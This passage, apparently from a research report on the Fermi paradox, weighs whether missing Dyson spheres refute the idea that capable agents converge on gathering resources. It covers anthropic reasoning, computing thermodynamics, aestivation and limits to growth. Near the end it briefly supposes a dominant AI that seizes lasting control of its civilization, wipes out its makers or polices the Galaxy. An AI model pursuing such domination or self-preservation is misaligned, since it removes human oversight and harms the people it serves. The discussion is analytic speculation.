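The consequences of SSA depend on the reference class. If it contains only civilizations that haven't yet expanded, our existence provides little evidence about *q*, and the calculations without SIA remain roughly unchanged. Under a broad prior, humanity could then be alone and the expansion claim could still be true. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the rules using three priors, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic about how easily life arises. Given that nobody has seen an expander, the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is 64 to 92 percent under SSA with this narrow class, compared with less than 0.1 percent under SIA.

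The same study fails to reproduce a result from the grabby aliens model, which implicitly uses this class, and in which humanity's early date is evidence that expanders exist. In the study's version, SSA mostly explains the date by favouring worlds where planets don't stay habitable much longer than Earth, so humanity isn't early. That finding is sensitive to the shortest habitable period the prior allows.

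If the class also includes the inhabitants of expanded civilizations, *q* falls again. Expanded civilizations would eventually contain far more observers than young ones, so belonging to a young one would be unlikely. When expanders are rare, their total population is roughly proportional to *r* × *q* × v³, while the number of civilizations like ours is proportional to *r*. Our share of all observers is therefore proportional to 1/(qv³), the same penalty as under SIA. Grace found similar agreement in her thesis work. Her *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* (2010) explains that SSA generally makes future filter steps look larger and past ones smaller, but only for steps between stages of development that at least partly belong to the reference class. So SSA makes the filter ahead of humanity look larger only if the class includes people who have already passed it, and there is no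 agreed way to decide whether it should.

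## Whether capturing a whole star is what a resource-maximizing agent would do

According to the convergence thesis, capable agents of almost any kind want more energy and matter. Whether they would build warm, visible spheres around stars is a separate engineering question. Even if such agents ran the whole galaxy, they might collect starlight at a temperature that few telescopes cover, collect it much later, or use a different source of power.

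### How quickly a sphere repays its builder

Starlight that nobody captures is lost permanently, and capturing it takes little energy compared with what a star emits. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would contain about as much material as the Earth. Lacki (2025) estimates in *Ground to Dust* that pulling an Earth apart would take as much energy as the Sun emits in a few days. A finished shell would therefore recover the energy spent on mining its material in about a week. If making and moving the collectors took a hundred times as much energy, the shell would recover it in about two years, a tiny fraction of the billions of years the Sun will continue to shine.

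An agent short of material would build a small swarm close to its star. Wright calculates that the first collectors do the most work at about 1.6 times the star's radius, where they would be at roughly 4,600 K. No solid survives that temperature, so in practice the machinery's melting point would limit how close it could be. Returns per gram of material drop sharply once a swarm uses about a tenth of the starlight. A maximizer would keep building anyway, because using the material of a planet that had no better use would still gain it something.

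The result might be a swarm with gaps rather than a closed shell. Collectors on random orbits increasingly shade one another, and the best swarms in Wright's model let about 5 to 14 percent of the light through. From outside, the star would look far too dim and would glow in the near or mid-infrared.

So an agent that wants energy and can build self-copying factories needs a reason not to enclose its star. People have proposed several.

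### Computing in the cold

One proposal is that advanced agents mostly want to compute, and that computing takes less energy in the cold. The argument rests on a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Suppose a memory cell might hold either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds entropy Q/T, so Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and:

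Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K it takes a hundredth of that, so each joule pays for a hundred times as many erasures. (Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder computer saves.)

Computers can erase more bits per joule at lower temperatures, but the gain is too small to support the argument, sometimes made, for skipping the star and settling somewhere dark. A planet-sized computer running at 30 K on a billionth of its star's light would get ten times as many erasures per joule as a sphere at 300 K that captured all the light, but it would make only a hundred-millionth as many erasures in total.

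A better version of the idea is to enclose the star in a bigger, colder sphere. For an ideal computing sphere, Wright derives the number of erasures per second as:

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

L is the star's output and T\* its surface temperature. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries off a third more entropy per joule than ordinary heat flow does. For the Sun, this gives:

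| Temperature | Area (300 K = 1) | Erasures per second | Erasures per unit of area (300 K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.008 | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 32 |
| 300 K | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 30 K | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.001 |
| 3 K | 100 million | 1.8 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.000001 |

The hundredfold gain at 3 K requires a hundred million times the area. Even if the sphere were built from the thinnest sheets that sunlight wouldn't blow away, it would need more than 30 times the mass of Jupiter. The last row also leaves out the background radiation falling on the sphere, which would be a serious problem at 3 K.

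Wright suggested in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that computing might favour larger and colder spheres than other activities do, though with strongly diminishing returns. The 2023 paper concludes that small, hot spheres are better. The computing rate grows only as the fourth root of a sphere's mass, so doubling the material adds about 20 percent. As long as unclaimed stars remain within reach, an agent therefore gains more by enclosing another star than by building a larger, colder sphere around the first. With 16 times the material for one sphere, it could double its computing around one star, or enclose 16 stars and get 16 times as much.

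Two considerations could still favour colder waste heat. First, Wright's result assumes computers that work at Landauer's limit. If an agent's computers instead use a fixed amount of energy per operation at any temperature, nested shells become worthwhile, because each shell can reuse the heat of the one inside it. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K would get about 3.6 times the star's output in useful work, and only the coldest would be visible from outside. Second, *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that the best temperature depends on which resource runs out first. If building material is scarce, waste heat stays warm, and infrared searches are the right ones. If the total energy available over cosmic time is the limit, waste heat becomes much colder and shifts to submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and microwaves.

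Under either exception, the star would still not look ordinary if the agent took most of its light. WISE could fail to detect a cold sphere, but the star inside would still be missing from visible-light surveys. The star would look normal only if the agent harvested a small fraction of its light, and it would then be surrounded by a faint submillimetre halo.

### Waiting for a colder universe

If cold is valuable, an agent could also wait for the universe to cool. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that old civilizations have already spread widely and are now dormant. It calls this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot summers. The sky's background radiation is at 2.7 K today, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. By Landauer's formula, a joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰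 times as many bits. The Earth's mass, converted to energy, would then power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

The full factor of 10³⁰ is unrealistic, because a civilization that cold would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. The paper's more practical design runs at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, a temperature the sky will reach in about 270 billion years. That is still a gain by a factor of about 270 million.

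The aestivation hypothesis keeps the convergence thesis, for which Sandberg and colleagues cite Bostrom, but drops the need to capture starlight now. A star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass by shining over its lifetime, so an agent that will eventually be able to turn any matter into energy wastes almost nothing by leaving the stars alone. If the agent can never do better than fusion, the loss is roughly a seventh of the star's usable energy, which is still tiny compared with a 270-million-fold gain. Sandberg and colleagues say that if shining did waste a lot, aestivators should put the stars out or enclose them, and astronomers would have noticed.

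Some aestivators would be conspicuous for other reasons. An aestivator that wanted to preserve ordinary matter might stop very massive stars from forming, since these collapse into black holes, and its galaxy would then have too few bright blue stars. If it also wanted to keep the dark matter around galaxies, it would try to prevent them from colliding. Moving a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would give off about as much power as 500 trillion Suns. Nobody has seen anything like that, so Sandberg and colleagues infer that any aestivators nearby must have more limited aims.

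Bennett and colleagues, however, point out a flaw in the thermodynamics. The argument works only if a computer has to dump its entropy into the sky. Today's universe is full of other places to put it, and one bit of order in any of them can erase one bit of error, now or later. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when an agent controls all the matter it can reach and has run all of it down to equilibrium. Until then, the cooling sky is a reason to take more resources, including inert matter, which could at least form the walls of boxes that trap background radiation to store entropy.

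This reply is convincing as far as it goes, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarizes the original argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might change the conclusion again. If the reply is right, the empty sky is harder to reconcile with expansion. Their ideal agent tries to stop every process that wastes order irreversibly, and a star shining freely into space is among the most wasteful. Such an agent would have a motive to enclose stars or put them out.

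### Better fuel than starlight

A star is a poor way to turn matter into energy. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (Hsiao, Goto and colleagues, 2021) compares stars with the disc of hot gas that forms when matter falls into a black hole. A star releases 0.07 percent of its mass as energy over its whole life, while the disc releases 5.7 percent of the infalling mass if the black hole isn't spinning and 39.9 percent if it spins as fast as possible. A black hole of up to 20 solar masses could supply about 100,000 times the Sun's output. At the highest efficiency, this would take half the Moon's mass in fuel each year, by a rough calculation.

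A structure that draws its power from a black hole would be no easier to hide. Hsiao and colleagues find that existing telescopes could detect its waste heat from 33,000 light-years away, at wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. *Microlensing Signatures of Dyson Sphere-like Structures around Primordial Black Holes* (2025) considers black holes left over from the early universe and adds another possible sign, the brief magnification of a background star by the black hole's gravity.

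*Type III Dyson Sphere of Highly Advanced Civilizations* (2011) proposes collecting power around the giant black hole at a galaxy's centre, which would supply more than 100 million times as much as a stellar Dyson sphere, and suggests throwing the waste energy into the hole. The hole could take waste matter, but not most of the waste heat. A black hole needs 33 million solar masses to absorb the heat from one Sun's power. The required mass grows with the square root of the power, so 100 million Suns' power would require 330 billion solar masses, more than any known black hole has.

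An agent that could draw power from black holes would have much less need for starlight, which would provide only about a six-hundredth of the energy it could get from the same matter. But starlight collectors would still gather more energy within a few years than it took to build them, so an agent that wanted as much energy as possible would use both sources. An agent that merely wanted plenty might leave the stars alone, in which case its heat would have to be looked for around black holes.

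A more patient agent could save the fuel by removing mass from stars, which lowers the pressure in their cores and makes them burn more slowly. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) calculates that starting now could add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's stable life. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) simulates removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, about a twentieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Over 5.1 billion years, this would remove 13 percent of the Sun's mass. Lifting mass at that rate would take less than a thousandth of the Sun's energy output, so the work could be almost invisible.

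Those schemes aim to keep a planet habitable. An agent that wanted to save nearly all the fuel would have to take the star apart, which would require as much energy as the star emits in tens of millions of years. To do that, it would need something very like a Dyson sphere. A galaxy full of dismantled stars would keep its mass and rotation speed but lose its light, which is the anomaly that Annis and Zackrisson looked for.

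### Whether a swarm can last

Even if a sphere were worth building, Lacki questions whether it would last. A Dyson swarm needs collectors at every angle around the star, so their orbits cross and they can collide at tens of kilometres per second. If nobody steers the collectors, a dense swarm with random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun destroys itself within about a year. Each collision throws out fragments that cause more collisions, until only dust and gas remain.

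The builders could make the swarm last longer by putting the collectors in circular belts that never cross, each tilted slightly more than the last. But other bodies in the system gradually pull the belts out of shape. Jupiter would wreck such a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun in a few hundred thousand years, and a close companion star could do it in thousands of years.

Correcting these distortions looks fairly easy for an agent that is still around. Collectors can steer by reflecting starlight. Lacki calculates that sunlight could change the speed of even very heavy collectors, with a mass of one tonne per square metre, by about 0.14 kilometres per second every thousand years. Correcting a typical distortion takes a change of about 0.3 kilometres per second, and in a system like the Sun's the distortions need tens of thousands of years to build up. The builders could also eject the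 planets that cause them. Ejecting a planet like Jupiter would take decades of the Sun's energy output.

We can therefore learn little from Lacki's result about whether a resource-maximizing agent would build a sphere, but a good deal about what astronomers should find if such agents die out. Abandoned swarms don't leave lasting ruins, so a survey can detect only those still being maintained. If each swarm in a spreading civilization lasted a million years and the civilization took 100 million years to cross its galaxy, only about 1 percent of the stars would be enclosed at any time. Lacki describes this as a thin glowing front moving through the galaxy, which G-HAT would have missed.

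The front would leave damage behind it, perhaps including whole regions stripped of planets. A star whose swarm covers only some angles might also seem to vanish and later return as the Earth drifted behind the covered part. But the thin front explains an empty sky only if the builders fail everywhere behind it, even though Bostrom lists self-preservation among the things capable agents pursue. An agent that could enclose a star and keep its goals would presumably also keep up the repairs.

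### Spreading first and harvesting later

An agent in a hurry might launch probes before capturing whole stars for energy, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, while a star left alone for its whole life loses only a fraction of a percent of its mass. This doesn't explain much by itself. Even the slowest launches in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan tie up a Dyson swarm for only about 11,000 years, and once the swarm exists there is no obvious reason to take it down. Delaying the capture of stars would explain what astronomers see only if the delay lasted hundreds of millions or billions of years, and the agent would then need a further motive, such as aestivation.

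*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a form of expansion that never reaches the stage of capturing a whole star. Once a civilization has self-maintaining robotic industry in space, launching small probes becomes so easy that some civilization would surely do it. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts after a few million years, and probes could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years.

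In Ivliev's account, a civilization builds backup outposts to insure against a disaster that would destroy it if it lived in one place. The backups are worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance of such a disaster per billion years, V is the value the civilization puts on survival, and c is how much of its budget the backups use. Because c is tiny, almost any concern for the future is enough to justify them. The outposts would be small and mostly idle, and they would copy themselves with restraint. They would not dim any stars, so the traces to look for are old machines on the Moon or among the asteroids.

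The inequality shows that a little expansion is worthwhile, but leaves open whether more would be. An agent that values energy for its own projects and already has machines at a billion stars could have each of them start a swarm that would collect the energy used to build it within years. Ivliev answers that a prudent AI would limit replication because runaway copies are dangerous. That fear is reasonable, but an AI that acted on it would be much less interested in resources than the convergence thesis predicts. Ivliev also argues that civilizations differ too much for all of them to stay at home, but by the same reasoning some of the ones that leave should be conspicuous.

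### When every sky fits the thesis

The options differ in how much they give up:

| Option | Does the agent take most of the starlight? | What astronomers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Small, hot sphere | Yes | A dim star with a near- or mid-infrared glow |
| Large, cold sphere | Yes | A missing star with a far-infrared or submillimetre glow |
| Aestivation | No | Perhaps nothing, perhaps too few massive stars |
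| Black-hole power | Not necessarily | Waste heat around black holes |
| Dismantled stars | It removes the stars | Galaxies too faint for their rotation |
| Swarms that soon fail | Only briefly | A thin glowing front |
| Quiet expansion | No | Small machines in the Solar System |

Under aestivation, the convergence thesis is true and the expansion claim is false, because the agents want all resources but capture almost no light. The same would be true of agents satisfied with black-hole power. Anyone who wants to keep the thesis can therefore attribute the absence of Dyson spheres to engineering. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* criticizes such explanations in general, because people often adopt them only to account for the silence, without independent support. They can also be hard to test. Under Ivliev's hypothesis, neither outcome of a search for small artefacts would count against the idea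 that civilizations with the necessary industry expand. Finding artefacts would confirm quiet expansion, while Ivliev would take finding none to mean that such civilizations are rare.

The price of the move is easy to calculate. Suppose civilizations are common enough, and searches good enough, that astronomers would certainly have noticed visible expanders. Suppose also that all resource-maximizing agents choose the same best method, because they face the same physics, and let *h* be the probability, assigned before looking, that this method is invisible. Someone who starts with 50 percent confidence in the convergence thesis, and thinks the sky would certainly look empty if it were false, should end up with:

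| *h* | Confidence after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

If *h* is 100 percent, finding no megastructures can't count against the thesis, because the thesis no longer predicts visible ones. Finding a Dyson sphere would then be evidence against the thesis, which hardly any of its supporters would accept. The value of *h* also has to come from before the searches. Dyson expected visible spheres in 1960, more than 20 years before IRAS mapped the infrared sky, so a defender can't claim that nobody predicted them.

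The engineering supports only a modest *h*. Capturing a star soon yields more energy than it takes, black-hole power gives off plenty of heat, and a living agent can maintain its swarm. Aestivation is the best candidate for an optimal strategy that we couldn't see, but its main argument has a gap. Quiet expansion suits agents that don't want many resources. *h* should be lower still if agents choose different methods, because a few percent of them building ordinary spheres would be enough to produce visible megastructures. Sandberg and colleagues concede that one unusual civilization could invalidate their explanation, and they suggest that aestivators leave machines behind to stop others from using the resources.

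Astronomers' searches so far could have missed cold spheres. The large infrared surveys would miss a galaxy that turned its starlight into heat at 30 K, and astronomers have applied the missing-starlight test to only about 1,500 galaxies. But a far-infrared or submillimetre survey could refute the prediction that maximizers run cold. Aestivation is also testable, at least in the versions where agents move galaxies or suppress massive stars. Sandberg and colleagues described those signs themselves, and they say the idea came from asking what the best future for a civilization would be, not from trying to explain the silence.

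## Slow growth and self-restraint as counterexamples to universal expansion

Capturing a star's light soon yields more energy than it takes, so a civilization that doesn't do it has probably stopped growing for some reason other than the energy required. It might prefer to stay small, or it might have reached a limit or collapsed. This could explain the absence of visible megastructures only if nearly every civilization stopped growing and never started again.

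### Why slow growth isn't enough

Humanity's growth record is the only one anyone can study. US energy use grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1650 to 2009, according to *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), an essay on the physicist's blog Do the Math. Part of that growth came from a few small colonies spreading across a continent. World energy use has grown sixfold in the roughly 75 years since the energy industry's main statistical review first appeared, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. That is about 2.4 percent a year.

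Recent growth is slower. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) puts it at 1.7 percent for 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts it at 1.3 percent, just below the average for the previous decade.

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun puts out 20 trillion times as much. At a steady annual growth rate g, supply would reach the Sun's output in ln(20 trillion) / ln(1 + g) years.

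| Annual growth | Basis for the rate | Years to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | US energy use, 1650–2009 | 1,100 |
| 2.3% | Doubling every 30 years | 1,350 |
| 1.7% | World in 2025, higher estimate | 1,800 |
| 1.3% | World in 2025, lower estimate | 2,400 |
| 1% | Kardashev's assumption in 1964 | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | Invented | 31,000 |
| 0.001% | Invented | 3 million |

Do the Math also gets 1,350 years for annual growth of 2.3 percent. All these times are tiny compared with the Galaxy's age of about ten billion years. If a civilization at humanity's present level a billion years ago still used less than its star's output today, its growth would have averaged less than 0.000003 percent a year. Slow growth therefore can't explain the absence of visible megastructures unless it is close to zero.

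Past growth in energy use can't show that growth will continue. US energy use rose by about four and a half powers of ten in 360 years, and world energy use would have to rise by another 13 to match the Sun's output. On the Earth's surface, growth has to stop much sooner. Wright and colleagues calculate that if energy use doubled every 30 years, it would take about 400 years to match all the sunlight reaching the Earth. If that energy came from sources other than sunlight, it would warm the planet by about 50 degrees Celsius. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, cite an estimate that even 1 percent growth would make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years. But they point out that this heat could push a civilization to spread into space, where it has more room to radiate.

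### Growth that outruns light

Exponential growth can't continue forever, even in space. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, quote Kardashev's calculation that energy use growing 1 percent a year would match the Sun's output after 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion stars after 5,800. A civilization growing at that rate would have only 2,600 years to expand from one star to the whole galaxy, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross.

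In 2002 Colin McInnes turned this problem into an explanation for the empty sky, which he called the light cage. Suppose a civilization's energy supply is proportional to the volume it occupies, and therefore to the cube of its radius, R. For the supply to grow at a rate g, the radius has to grow at g/3, so the frontier has to move at gR/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when:

R = 3c/g

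At 1 percent growth, the limit is a radius of 300 light-years, which would include roughly 400,000 stars near the Sun. If ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit falls to 30 light-years and a few hundred stars.

As Wright and colleagues describe the hypothesis, a civilization that hits this limit either collapses and dies out or agrees to stop growing. They object that it could instead grow more slowly. If the frontier kept moving at a constant speed, the occupied volume would still increase with the cube of time. The light cage also doesn't help explain why stars near us look ordinary, because a civilization growing at 1 percent would have enclosed hundreds of stars before the limit constrained it.

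### Collapse or moderation

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that other civilizations face the same limits to growth as ours. A society that uses resources faster than they regenerate eventually runs out, and must then slow down or collapse. The Earth's mass and sunlight are fixed, so exponential growth in the use of its resources can't last. If the same is true elsewhere, fast-growing civilizations would be short-lived, while slow-growing ones might be common but not yet have reached us.

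Their evidence comes from human societies. They give Easter Island as an example of a population that declined after exhausting its resources, although more recent genetic evidence counts against a collapse there. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert show that intelligent people don't always expand. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) defends the sustainability solution by arguing that Hart's expectation rests on a distorted view of human history as a series of colonial expansions, which leaves out most societies that have existed.

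That point is fair for typical societies, but atypical ones could still fill a galaxy. Wright and colleagues cite early humans, who spread out of Africa on foot with no common plan. Some tribes must have managed their land badly, but others could always move on, so local failures didn't stop the species from spreading. A young spacefaring civilization could move on to unclaimed stars in the same way.

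Slow growth at home doesn't prevent settlement, since in Wright and colleagues' model a civilization fills the Galaxy without any population growth. They argue that sustainability would speed up settlement, because long-lived settlements can keep launching ships. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves accept that a slow-growing civilization might be able to colonize space, and they recommend searching the Solar System for probes from such a civilization.

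Wright and colleagues' reply is stronger against the claim that nobody would have come here than against the claim that nobody would capture much starlight. They concede that if every lasting civilization uses little energy, a settled galaxy might give off too little heat to detect. Such a galaxy would still contradict the expansion claim, even though it was full of settlers.

### Cities that grow too fast

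Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a more specific reason for growth to end in a crisis. Research on cities has found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use rise faster than population. They are proportional to N^β, where N is the population and β is around 1.2 for several of these measures. A city with ten times as many people would therefore have about 16 times as much of each. The growth equation that goes with this finding has the form:

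dN/dt = aN^β − bN

Here a depends on the resources the city produces, and b on what it takes to support each person. If β is above 1 and the first term is larger, the population grows toward infinity in finite time. Resources run out before then, so the city has to change how it works, for instance through a major invention, and start a new cycle. The time available for each cycle is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so bigger populations need major innovations more often.

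Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole Earth into a single city of this kind. Eventually, a crisis would arrive before the civilization could find a way round it, and the civilization would collapse, which they call asymptotic burnout. A civilization that saw the danger in time could escape by giving up growth for stability, which they call a homeostatic awakening. Either way, it would not capture the light of its galaxy.

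If β is 1.2, the cycles shorten slowly, since the population has to grow 32-fold to halve their length. Wong and Bartlett say that a civilization with β between 1 and 2 could in theory meet every deadline. But that holds only if each cycle adds about the same number of people. If each cycle multiplies the population by the same factor, infinitely many deadlines fall within a finite time for any β above 1.

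Wong and Bartlett say there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis. They see signs that societies can choose stability in the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the cut in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. In each case people restricted one harmful activity while the world economy continued to grow, so these examples provide little evidence about whether a civilization can give up growth altogether. Their closest example is Bhutan, whose government aims to maximize "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output, and they admit that it may be a special case.

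Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern found in cities need not hold for whole civilizations. It doesn't hold for all cities either, since the average scaling exponent (β) for crime in India is 0.87. They also argue that ancient collapses were local reorganizations. Persia took over Babylon's administration, and the Eastern Roman Empire flourished after the Western one fell. Jackson and Criado-Perez expect governments to get better at foreseeing crises, which is debatable, but their objection requires only that a few civilizations keep growing.

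Distance weakens the burnout hypothesis further. The crisis comes from huge numbers of people influencing one another quickly, and colonies separated by years of signal delay can't behave like one city. Burnout would therefore have to happen before the first self-sufficient colony left to prevent expansion. It would also have to happen every time, because Wong and Bartlett expect survivors, or another species on the same planet, to build new civilizations after a collapse, and each would have its own chance to expand.

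### Ten futures for the Earth

Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried to replace simple extrapolation with detailed scenarios for the Earth 1,000 years from now. They combined different economic, political, social and technological conditions, discarded contradictory combinations, and worked out what each remaining society would build to meet its needs. The table adds how much longer each growing society would take to reach the Sun's output if its average growth rate continued.

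| Scenario | Energy use after 1,000 years (today = 1) | Average annual growth | Further years to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 | 0.98% | 2,100 |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 | 0.35% | 7,800 |
| Wild West | 13 | 0.26% | 11,000 |
| Big Brother Is Watching | 3 | 0.12% | 25,000 |
| Ouroboros | 3 | Cycles of growth and collapse | Unclear |
| Five stable scenarios | 0.05 to 5 | None by the end | Never |

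Only the Deus Ex Machina scenario includes parts of a Dyson sphere. In it, an AI civilization transforms the other planets and leaves the Earth to humans.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues stress that they don't know how likely any scenario is and that counting scenarios doesn't give a probability, so their work doesn't show that only one future in ten leads to Dyson spheres. They also assume that each person uses 75 gigajoules a year, close to today's world average, so energy use can grow only if the population does. Energy use per person has nearly doubled since the early 1950s, so this assumption makes growth slower than the historical record suggests. Even so, four of the ten societies are on course to use a star's whole output within the next 26,000 years.

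The scenarios are more useful for showing that a civilization can spread without using much more energy. In one called Out of Eden, machines and people range from Mercury to the edge of the Solar System on about three times today's energy supply. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis conclude that growth in energy use and growth in territory may have little to do with each other, although Kardashev's scale leads people to treat them as one process. A later paper in the series, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), acknowledges the more basic limitation that alien technology might have almost nothing in common with Earth's.

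### A ceiling on technology

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, and that all of them stop advancing at a level somewhat above ours. Building on the scale of a star would then be "impossible or pointless or both". Corbet calls this principle "radical mundanity".

The "impossible" version has an advantage over explanations based on politics or culture, because a limit set by physics would apply to every civilization, whatever its biology or values. But the evidence for such a limit is thin. Corbet cites slower progress in computer chips and research suggesting that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive. These trends cover only a few decades and mostly predate the use of AI in research.

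Corbet supports the "pointless" version by pointing out that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, so a civilization with a stable population might not need much more energy. But world energy use has kept rising, and US demand grew unusually fast in 2025. The International Energy Agency attributes half the growth in US electricity use that year to data centres.

The ceiling would also have to be surprisingly low. A Dyson swarm needs large numbers of solar collectors and factories that can make more factories, but no new physics. Living cells show that self-copying machinery is possible. Corbet accepts that people might reach the nearest stars with current or near-future technology, so the ceiling would have to allow starships but rule out mass production in orbit.

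Corbet identifies self-copying probes as the weakest point of the argument. If civilizations can build them, something has to stop all 100,000 civilizations from filling the Galaxy. Corbet suggests that they fear what the probes might become and grow bored after finding a few civilizations much like their own. Both are reasons for choosing not to expand, so the explanation no longer relies on physics alone. A single Dyson sphere or alien artefact would be enough to refute the hypothesis.

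### Every civilization, every colony, all of time

Wright and colleagues argue that unsustainable growth can explain the empty sky only if three conditions are met. Some mechanism must make growing civilizations collapse or stop growing. It must also prevent them from founding colonies, since limiting growth at home is not enough. Finally, to avoid the monocultural fallacy, it must work for every species, colony and period.

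The hardest part of self-restraint may be maintaining it long enough. A civilization with only a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning restraint in any thousand years has a 37 percent chance of remaining restrained for a billion years. The chance that ten such civilizations all do so is about one in 22,000. Even a short lapse could be visible, because a civilization growing at 2.3 percent annually would go from humanity's present energy use to the output of a star in 1,350 years.

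The more colonies a civilization founds, the more likely it is that self-restraint will lapse somewhere. Messages between colonies would be slow, which would let their cultures drift apart. Wright and colleagues argue that distance also weakens the threat of force, because an "interstellar Napoleon" could not hope to control colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. A civilization that never founds a colony avoids this problem, but it still has to stay at home for as long as it exists.

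The fallacy is a good objection to explanations that depend on many groups independently making the same choice, but it is much weaker if a single agent can make the choice for everyone.

### Restraint by force

An AI powerful enough to dominate its civilization might keep the same goals indefinitely and prevent anyone from acting against them. Some people argue that the lack of any sign of aliens is evidence for such AIs. They think humanity is unlikely to be the first civilization in the Galaxy, so earlier ones must have stayed small. They doubt that diverse populations would restrain themselves, or that an AI could persuade everyone to do so permanently. An AI could wipe out its makers, but that would explain the lack of signs only if the AI then didn't expand either. They conclude that the most likely explanation is an AI that stays in control and forbids expansion.

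The argument depends heavily on humanity not being the first civilization. That is far from certain under a broad prior for how often life and intelligence arise. If no earlier civilization existed, self-restraint cannot explain the absence of visible megastructures.

A dominant AI also enforces uniformity within only one civilization. Every civilization would need its own enforcer that prefers to stay small. If each enforcer independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring that, the chance that all of them do is 35 percent for ten enforcers and about one in 38,000 for 100. An enforcer that wanted to expand would be at least as visible as a civilization with no enforcer. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason nearly all dominant AIs would prefer to stay small, and the convergence thesis predicts the opposite.

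A single enforcer could avoid this difficulty by policing the whole Galaxy. Policing would be fairly easy within one planetary system, because signals cross it in hours, but it is much harder between stars. If a civilization started at humanity's present energy use and grew at 2.3 percent a year, an enforcer more than about 670 light-years away couldn't learn of the growth and respond before the civilization was using its star's whole output, even if the response travelled at the speed of light. Factories that copied themselves could speed up growth and make that distance far shorter.

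The enforcer would therefore need guards throughout the Galaxy, with authority to act on their own. It might use copies of itself, which would start with identical goals and could check themselves for errors. Distance is thus a weaker objection to a machine than to an emperor. The copies would still have to remain loyal for millions of years, though, while exchanging messages that took centuries to arrive. Such a network would also be a form of expansion, because even if it left the stars shining normally, it would have spread across the Galaxy and taken control of what happened there.

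### Unwilling or unable

One way to tell whether any of these explanations contradicts the convergence thesis is to ask whether the civilization would gather more resources if doing so were safe and easy. If it would, only an obstacle is stopping it, and the explanation is consistent with the thesis.

| Explanation | What keeps the civilization small | Convergence thesis, if the explanation is true |
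|---|---|---|
| Light cage | The speed of light, followed by collapse or an agreement to stop | Survives if collapse stops growth |
| Sustainability, by collapse | Exhausted resources | Survives |
| Sustainability, by slow growth | The danger of growing faster | Survives if growth really is dangerous |
| Burnout | Crises that outpace innovation | Survives |
| Homeostatic awakening | A lasting preference for stability | Contradicted if the preference outlasts the danger |
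| Mundanity, "impossible" | A limit on technology | Survives |
| Mundanity, "pointless" | No use for more energy | Contradicted |
| Enforced restraint | A dominant agent | Depends on the enforcer's reasons |

Slow growth can be consistent with the thesis. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes both survival and resources, so an agent that gives up some growth to avoid destroying itself is trading resources for survival. The same agent should start expanding once it can do so safely, for instance by moving its industry away from its home planet. If it still declined while most of its star's light went unused, that would be much better evidence against the thesis.

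An enforcer's motives matter in the same way. An enforcer is a counterexample if it has no use for the resources it keeps others from taking and would leave them alone even if it had no rivals. If it forbids expansion because it wants those resources for itself later, it is behaving much as Bostrom would expect.

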